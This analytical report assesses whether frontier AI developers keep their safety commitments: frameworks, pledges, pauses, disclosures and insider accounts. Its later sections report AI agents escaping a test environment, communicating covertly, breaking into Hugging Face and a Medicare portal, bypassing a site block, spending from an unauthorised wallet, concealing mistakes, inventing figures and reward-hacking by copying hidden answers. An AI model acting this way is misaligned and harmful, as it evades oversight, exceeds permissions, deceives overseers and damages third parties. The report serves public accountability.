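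Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33%, Meta's 21%, Google DeepMind's 20% and xAI's 16%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which other industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so the developers could do much better without inventing anything new.

The study measures what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises. A developer could score well and then ignore its framework, while a careful one would score badly if its document were vague. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its commitments were more explicit, but AI Lab Watch, a ranking that also counts other safety work, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Emirati company G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI helped it write, as the researchers disclose.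 Its rank suggests that advice on drafting can raise a score considerably.

Vague wording makes broken promises hard to identify. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. A developer that releases a risky model can then say the risk was not severe. Companies can also change their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

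### Late and missing model reports

xAI provides the clearest example of a missing report. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. The card appeared about six weeks later. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and that xAI left those limits out of the final version it published in August.

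Other cases depend on what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had described the first version as experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

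The White House commitments partly support OpenAI's explanation. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Limiting the commitments this way reasonably spares companies from writing long reports on minor updates. But it lets the developer decide whether the promise applies, and many people may use a model even if its developer calls it experimental.

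Developers were also slow to let governments test their models. Four agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided it by late April 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with the institute's American counterpart, so some of the delay may have come from setting up a new process.

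A wider study of disclosure suggests that companies publish information more readily when doing so helps them commercially. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclosed their training data, their safety tests and how people used their models. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their main model could do. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. The four included Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI.

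The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Cooperation clearly fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit information, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025.

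Some disclosure promises have been easier to keep. After unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led it to produce politically charged answers, xAI published the instructions in 2025 and promised to update them regularly. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025, six months before the Institute finished collecting evidence. xAI therefore published the instructions as promised, but may not have updated them regularly.

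### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The promise required an unusual sacrifice, because OpenAI could otherwise have used those chips to train new models or serve customers.

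The promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips by that date. The company might have meant that the team could use 20,000 chips for all four years, or that it would get one year's use of 20,000 chips spread over four years, which is 5,000 at a time. In either case, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the total grew to a million, 20,000 chips would be 2% of it.

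Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with it. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike, who resigned that month after a long disagreement with those leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. His statement supports the unnamed sources on the shortage, though it gives no figure. Because of the disagreement, his view of the leaders' priorities is not neutral.

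Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year into the four-year period. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research. That could be sensible, since safety researchers may have more influence if they work alongside the people who build the models. Leike soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over OpenAI's alignment research, followed him in August.

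When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligent systems. "Safety work" could include filtering harmful content from ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have needed to do anyway. OpenAI may have spent a great deal on safety overall, but outsiders could not check without figures showing which projects used the computing power.

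The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three other safety-focused teams that OpenAI went on to dissolve by 2026: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The list relies on a careers blog, and closing a team doesn't prove that its work stopped. Closing Preparedness is the most worrying, because OpenAI's safety framework requires testing its models for dangerous capabilities. According to the Report Card, OpenAI closed that team shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face, though the timing alone doesn't show that the closure contributed to the attack.

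OpenAI ranked first in the study of the White House commitments, even though it disbanded its Superalignment team during the period the study covered. Its 20% compute pledge to that team was separate from the White House commitments, so breaking it could not directly lower the score. The closest criterion was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, and OpenAI received no credit for that.

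### Does legal structure make a difference?

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest and broadest of the studies. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

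The Future of Life Institute's index gives Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot independently verify companies' claims. xAI did not answer the survey this time, so it had less chance to correct a bad impression. Companies also get credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a ban on superintelligence that the Institute itself promoted. None of the five developers' leaders endorsed the ban, so that indicator may lower their grades but should not change their order.

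The table compares the five developers' results. During the period each study covers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a charity or trust to protect their mission.

| Developer | White House promises with public evidence | Safety framework | Transparency, out of 100 | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 46 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35 | 2.28 |
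| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | 41 (Google) | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 31 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 14 | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in three of the four columns. This is the best evidence in these studies that structure helps, but it is weak. If structure made no difference and five companies finished in random order, these two would take the top two places in a given column one time in ten. The columns are also not independent, because all four studies draw on many of the same documents and the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's criteria for judging frameworks.

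The index is also partly circular as a test, because legal structure is itself one of the four indicators in its governance section. Converting the published grades back into points and leaving that section out gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears.

Differences among companies without a special structure are much larger. For example, Google DeepMind is far ahead of xAI, and neither has a charity or trust above it. On the White House promises, Anthropic leads Google by one question out of 30, and the researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their scores. On transparency, Google scores higher than OpenAI, and IBM, an ordinary listed company, has the highest score, 95.

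Membership of an industry group predicts the White House scores better than legal structure does. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that develops safety practices for advanced AI, and four of them had no special legal structure. Joining may have helped companies comply, but large companies with well-staffed policy teams are also more likely to join such a group and to document what they do.

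### What would a steward have done?

Agency theorists would expect companies to keep promises that are cheap, visible or good for business, and to neglect those that are costly and hard to check. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Companies published capability tests far more often than risk tests, and most signatories produced a framework but left its commitments vague. Rewards for reporting flaws fit less well, because they are visible, fairly cheap and help a company find its own mistakes, yet the average score for that commitment was only 34%. This suggests that companies probably break some promises through inattention rather than calculation.

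The 20% pledge is a better test of motive, because keeping it would have been expensive for OpenAI and few outsiders could have noticed a shortfall. If the Fortune report is right, OpenAI did not keep it. This is only one case, however, and the public record probably makes developers look worse than they are, because a developer that kept a similar promise would attract far less attention.

A steward might break a promise in good faith because it finds that the plan no longer serves its purpose and that the chips would do more good elsewhere. But it should then announce and explain the change, as Google did when it dropped its ban on weapons work. After the team had closed and senators had asked about the pledge, OpenAI instead offered a broader reading of it.

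OpenAI's leaders could still have been loyal stewards of the company in the 1997 sense if they sincerely believed that it needed the chips more for its products. But the pledge was to protect everyone from a technology that OpenAI itself considered dangerous. By Hernandez's broader standard, the leaders would have had to give up some of the company's growth to keep the pledge.

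## What do developers do when caution is costly?

Promising caution is easy, so a developer that cares about the public and one that only wants to look responsible will both do it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's leaders are stewards. If every developer publishes a safety policy, seeing one should not change that estimate. Now suppose that 60% of stewards would turn down a large contract on principle, but only 15% of self-interested managers would. If the leaders turn one down, the observer should raise the estimate to 80%.

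Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is weaker evidence if the developer also benefits from it. If refusing the contract attracts so many customers and recruits that 45% of self-interested managers would also refuse it, the estimate rises only to 57%. An observer therefore needs to know both what a developer gave up by acting cautiously and what it gained.

### How markets can wear down a social mission

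Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to stop caring about the harm they do, even when most of their shareholders do care. In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Shareholders who give the pollution enough weight would vote for the clean option. The company can still end up dirty, as a few invented prices for a takeover show:

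1. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company, which is worth $100. Anyone who refuses will be forced to sell at a rate of $110 if the bid succeeds.
2. Each small shareholder knows that one decision won't settle the outcome, and so feels hardly any responsibility for it. Selling pays better whether the bid succeeds or fails.
3. Everyone sells. The bidder switches to the dirty option and gains $30.
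4. Boards that expect such bids choose the dirty option first.

Nobody has a matching reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because it would cost $150 and be worth only $100 once clean.

Hart and Zingales acknowledged that American law had already made hostile bids difficult. They thought some drift would continue because many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price. A hostile bid for OpenAI or Anthropic would fail because ordinary shareholders can't choose most of the board.

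*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies staff and suppliers, rather than ordinary investors, as the main threat to a company's safety goals. A start-up short of cash pays its researchers, and sometimes the company that provides its computing power, partly in shares. Shareholders gain enormously if a risky strategy works and can lose no more than their stake if it fails, so they favour more risk than people on a salary would. Staff and suppliers also have far more power over the company than ordinary investors do. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft pressed its board to reinstate Sam Altman after it had dismissed him. The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals as one remedy. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually run for about three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear.

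Competition can add to the pressure, but Hart and Zingales doubted that it always drives out good behaviour, because falling prices also reduce the extra profit from behaving badly. They found it harder to judge cases where a rival is already behaving badly, and left open whether it is acceptable for a company to do harm that the rival would otherwise do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since had to answer that question in their safety frameworks.

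### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The promise changed considerably over the next three years.

| Version | What Anthropic said it would do |
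| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models |
| May 2025 | Not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable |
| February 2026 | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic had a clear lead, or if every competitor close to building one had strong safeguards |
| April 2026 | Keep those two conditions, and "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

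Firstpost reported in 2026 that Anthropic had removed its pause commitment and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic did drop the unconditional promise, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a conditional one. The conditional promise covers cases where Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful, which is when a developer loses least by being cautious. Anthropic made no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

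Anthropic argues that a pause in such a race could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether it would depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 4%, for a total of about 5%. A pause by Anthropic removes the 1%, but the rival may then face less pressure to be careful. If the rival's risk rises to 6%, the pause has increased the total risk. If it rises only to 4.5%, the pause has reduced it. Anthropic has to estimate these effects itself, and it has a strong commercial interest in concluding that a pause would do harm.

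Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they could not prove that it was high. Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, but it thought one company might be unable to achieve higher levels. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

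These are serious reasons, and Anthropic changed the policy openly, before the situation it described had arisen. But the original promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold under pressure. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast before he heard the sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders considered the commitments broken, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

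In 2023 Anthropic also committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. But in March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level in advance, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. A company cannot easily fail to meet safeguards it has not defined, so the 2023 promise to pause had weakened well before Anthropic rewrote it.

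Some later changes instead strengthened oversight. In April 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but this power doesn't let the trust or the reviewers make the company pause.

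The rewriting is the clearest case of drift in this record. It came about through competition rather than the takeovers in Hart and Zingales's model, and Anthropic's leaders may have been sincere.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

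OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous alternative is available. This is persuasive for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from a rival's model gains little from OpenAI's. It is much less persuasive for accidents. If a rival releases a model that might escape its developer's control, a second such model from OpenAI adds a new danger.

OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival. If its safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's scored 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. Still, a company that plans to lower its safeguards whenever its rivals do has little reason to promise a public announcement, and the announcement would give critics a chance to object.

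### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's largest known sacrifice came in a dispute with the US military. The company had sold the military Claude under contracts that prohibited certain uses, and it wanted assurances that nobody would use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the Trump administration then carried out its threat to label the company a supply chain risk, which could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

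Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Hundreds of millions were at risk from Pentagon work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. A $3 billion cut would be roughly a tenth of the company's revenue for those two quarters.

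Rao was asking a judge for help, so he had reason to estimate high. The rapid growth suggests the worst did not happen, though revenue might have grown faster without the label.

Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store a day later, according to Lightsource. The refusal may have helped with hiring too, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Dario Amodei has said he uses such advantages by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why.

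These benefits probably don't explain the decision. Anthropic knew about the threat and could not have counted on a surge in downloads to make up for lost business customers. At the time, the investment analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that this was "a nightmare situation for Anthropic". Fear of liability is a more plausible selfish motive, because a company whose model selected the wrong target would face public anger and possibly lawsuits. But Anthropic could have reduced that risk by quietly leaving the military market. Instead, it chose to fight for its limits.

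The courts have so far disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one. According to its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department acted after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

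CCIA, a technology industry association, called the ruling troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court was likely to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

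If the ruling stands, other developers will know that they can lose far more than one contract by limiting the government's use of their models. This threat is a different source of drift from the ones the theorists described. Google dropped its ban on weapons work a year before the designation, without facing any such threat.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will accept a large financial loss to keep a limit it has set. However, the refusal did not make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, because it could still train its next model at full speed.

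### Holding back the ability to hack

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had good grounds for caution.

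The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. No figure for the lost sales is public, but they can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which was about $7.7 billion per two months at the second quarter's rate. If general release would have raised that revenue by 5%, the delay cost just under $400 million. If it would have raised it by 20%, the delay cost about $1.5 billion.

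Self-interest could explain much of this decision. Criminals using the model could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and new regulation, and a model described as too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Anthropic could also wait without losing its lead. Two months is less than a third of a seven-month lead, so the decision resembles the first case in the rewritten policy, in which a developer that is ahead delays.

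Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had less room to add protections later because it planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Anyone can copy published weights and run them without supervision. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain (9.5 of 57.5 points).

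The commercial cost was probably small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the model led its open-weight rivals on a broad performance index. Moonshot may have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators or reassure foreign customers. Skilled users could train some of the missing knowledge back in. Even so, customers who test software security would have valued the higher score. Moonshot's decision also shows that a developer can give up some capability without the legal structures that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

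### A six-week delay and a rising share price

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead.

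Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Staff doing this work cannot build the next model at the same time, so the transfers are harder to dismiss as publicity than the delay alone.

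Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its 20 November share price, so a 7% rise would be worth about $105 billion. The delay may not explain the whole rise, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend. But if investors do reward visible caution, the usual form of amoral drift is weaker than Hart and Zingales feared, and a delay also reveals less about the motives behind it. Anthropic had a further reason to act, because safety campaigners had publicly declared earlier that month that it was not a safe AI lab.

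The delay counts against one sceptical prediction. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, it had slowed down slightly on its own.

### How long can a developer afford to wait?

The 1997 theory requires a time horizon of years, but the waits in these cases lasted weeks or months. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own. Six weeks can seem like a large sacrifice only when companies plan around a very close race.

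Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The Pentagon dispute supports the claim about revenue. The claims about giving up its lead and being willing to stop are harder to accept on present evidence, because Anthropic has remained among the leaders throughout and withdrew its unconditional promise to pause before keeping it could have meant falling behind.

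Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes protect its leaders from impatient investors, but a rival with a better model can still take its customers and staff. Competition has therefore left developers some room for caution, mostly when they are ahead or when caution improves their reputation, but not the long horizon that the theory requires. No frontier developer has yet waited long enough to fall clearly behind.

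## What did insiders and incidents reveal that company statements did not?

Developers made most of their sacrifices in public. There is less evidence of how they behave out of public view, and the best-documented cases come from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked some departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke out, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on 17 May, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024).

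Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never used the equity clause, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He said he was embarrassed by it and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also said staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month.

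Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents in April 2023 that included broad powers to take back former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release or lose the equity. Altman may have signed the documents without reading every clause, so his account could still be true. But other people at OpenAI had drafted these terms and presented them to departing employees.

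OpenAI changed its position within a week of the first story. On 23 May, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The clause could keep former staff quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, because few people will risk millions of dollars to find out whether a threat is serious. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Others presumably signed and kept quiet, so the shortage of public criticism from former staff before May 2024 is weak evidence of what they thought.

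These agreements are the strongest evidence in this section against OpenAI's claim to be a steward of the public interest. They were deliberate and secret, and they protected the company in a way that harmed the public. A manager devoted only to the organisation, as in the 1997 theory, might have defended them as protecting its reputation. A company that says its first duty is to humanity cannot use that defence, because former staff are among the few people who can warn the public about its technology.

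### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six of the 13, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated, a gap that California has since tried to narrow. They asked companies to make four promises:

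- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last promise is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may misjudge a risk and some confidential information would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A steward could make the other three with little difficulty. OpenAI had introduced an anonymous hotline that March, but it did not give staff a route to regulators or independent experts.

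### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without human direction. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They accessed credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

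Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they were using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and went public the next. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". An alert on 19 July had indeed led to the discovery, but the statement left out earlier warnings, which OpenAI described later in its technical report on the incident:

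| Date | What people inside OpenAI saw or did |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and took it offline. |
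| 6 July | OpenAI reported the flaw the agents had used to the software's maker. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. |

Nobody outside OpenAI was watching during these weeks. OpenAI reported the software flaw promptly, which protected other companies that used the same product. But it restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious breach of its own systems. It now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

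Poor communication explains much of this. Another team had seen the agents communicating with one another in May, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know this was happening or understand why it mattered. Stewardship theory is mainly about motives, and well-meaning people can be careless. Still, a longer pause would have slowed OpenAI's research, and people under pressure to move quickly may be more willing to put off acting on a warning.

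After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model that had caused most of the damage. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own report. California's attorney general is investigating separately.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data without anyone in Australia noticing, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

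OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after the internal record. Earlier in September, Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who says Altman did not mention the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites the Guardian for this. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

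The government was slow too. Staff read OpenAI's email a day late, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised to notify those affected immediately in future and said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Altman declined to appear. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that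 Albanese, who had criticised the delay, said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That promise was easier to make because a competitor was apologising, not Anthropic.

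Australia set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The government also planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Whether OpenAI broke Australian law appears to remain unresolved.

### When OpenAI chose to speak

OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board in May. OpenAI knew about this, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept quiet for weeks. The story came out in early September because two outside researchers searched the open web and found 15,000 edits, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

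In these three cases, OpenAI came forward soonest when someone else was likely to find out. In the Hugging Face case, it identified itself within a day, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of its internal systems. Australia had no such lead and waited about a month to hear from OpenAI. In the wiki case, OpenAI said nothing until outsiders had the evidence. Its email to Australia came no more than three days after the news about the wiki, which may be a coincidence.

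Agency theorists would predict this pattern, but with only three cases it could be chance. A new attack is also more urgent than an old breach found in a review of past tests. The Medicare case counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had stayed silent.

### The 19 published cases

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The first six reports described models that left themselves notes to conceal mistakes, and one that invented earnings figures for a California county.

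By 16 October the list had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four additions, all from June. OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI marked two of the four as critical. Earlier in October, Altman had said that further disclosures would be less severe than the incidents already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The new cases are consistent with that, since none seems as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

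This list is the best evidence here in OpenAI's favour. Much of it is embarrassing, and outsiders would probably have found few of the cases on their own. OpenAI also writes frankly about its mistakes in its technical report. The report describes an agent that earned a reward by copying a hidden answer. This supports a criticism from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, who wrote in September that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating.

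However, OpenAI began systematic reporting only after outsiders had exposed the wiki, and the framework is voluntary, so the company can still leave cases out. The long gaps between the incidents and their discovery suggest weak monitoring more than concealment. Even a well-intentioned company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, or help the people affected in the meantime.

### Coxon, Robinson and the case for leaving

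Jacob Coxon, who helped train new models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

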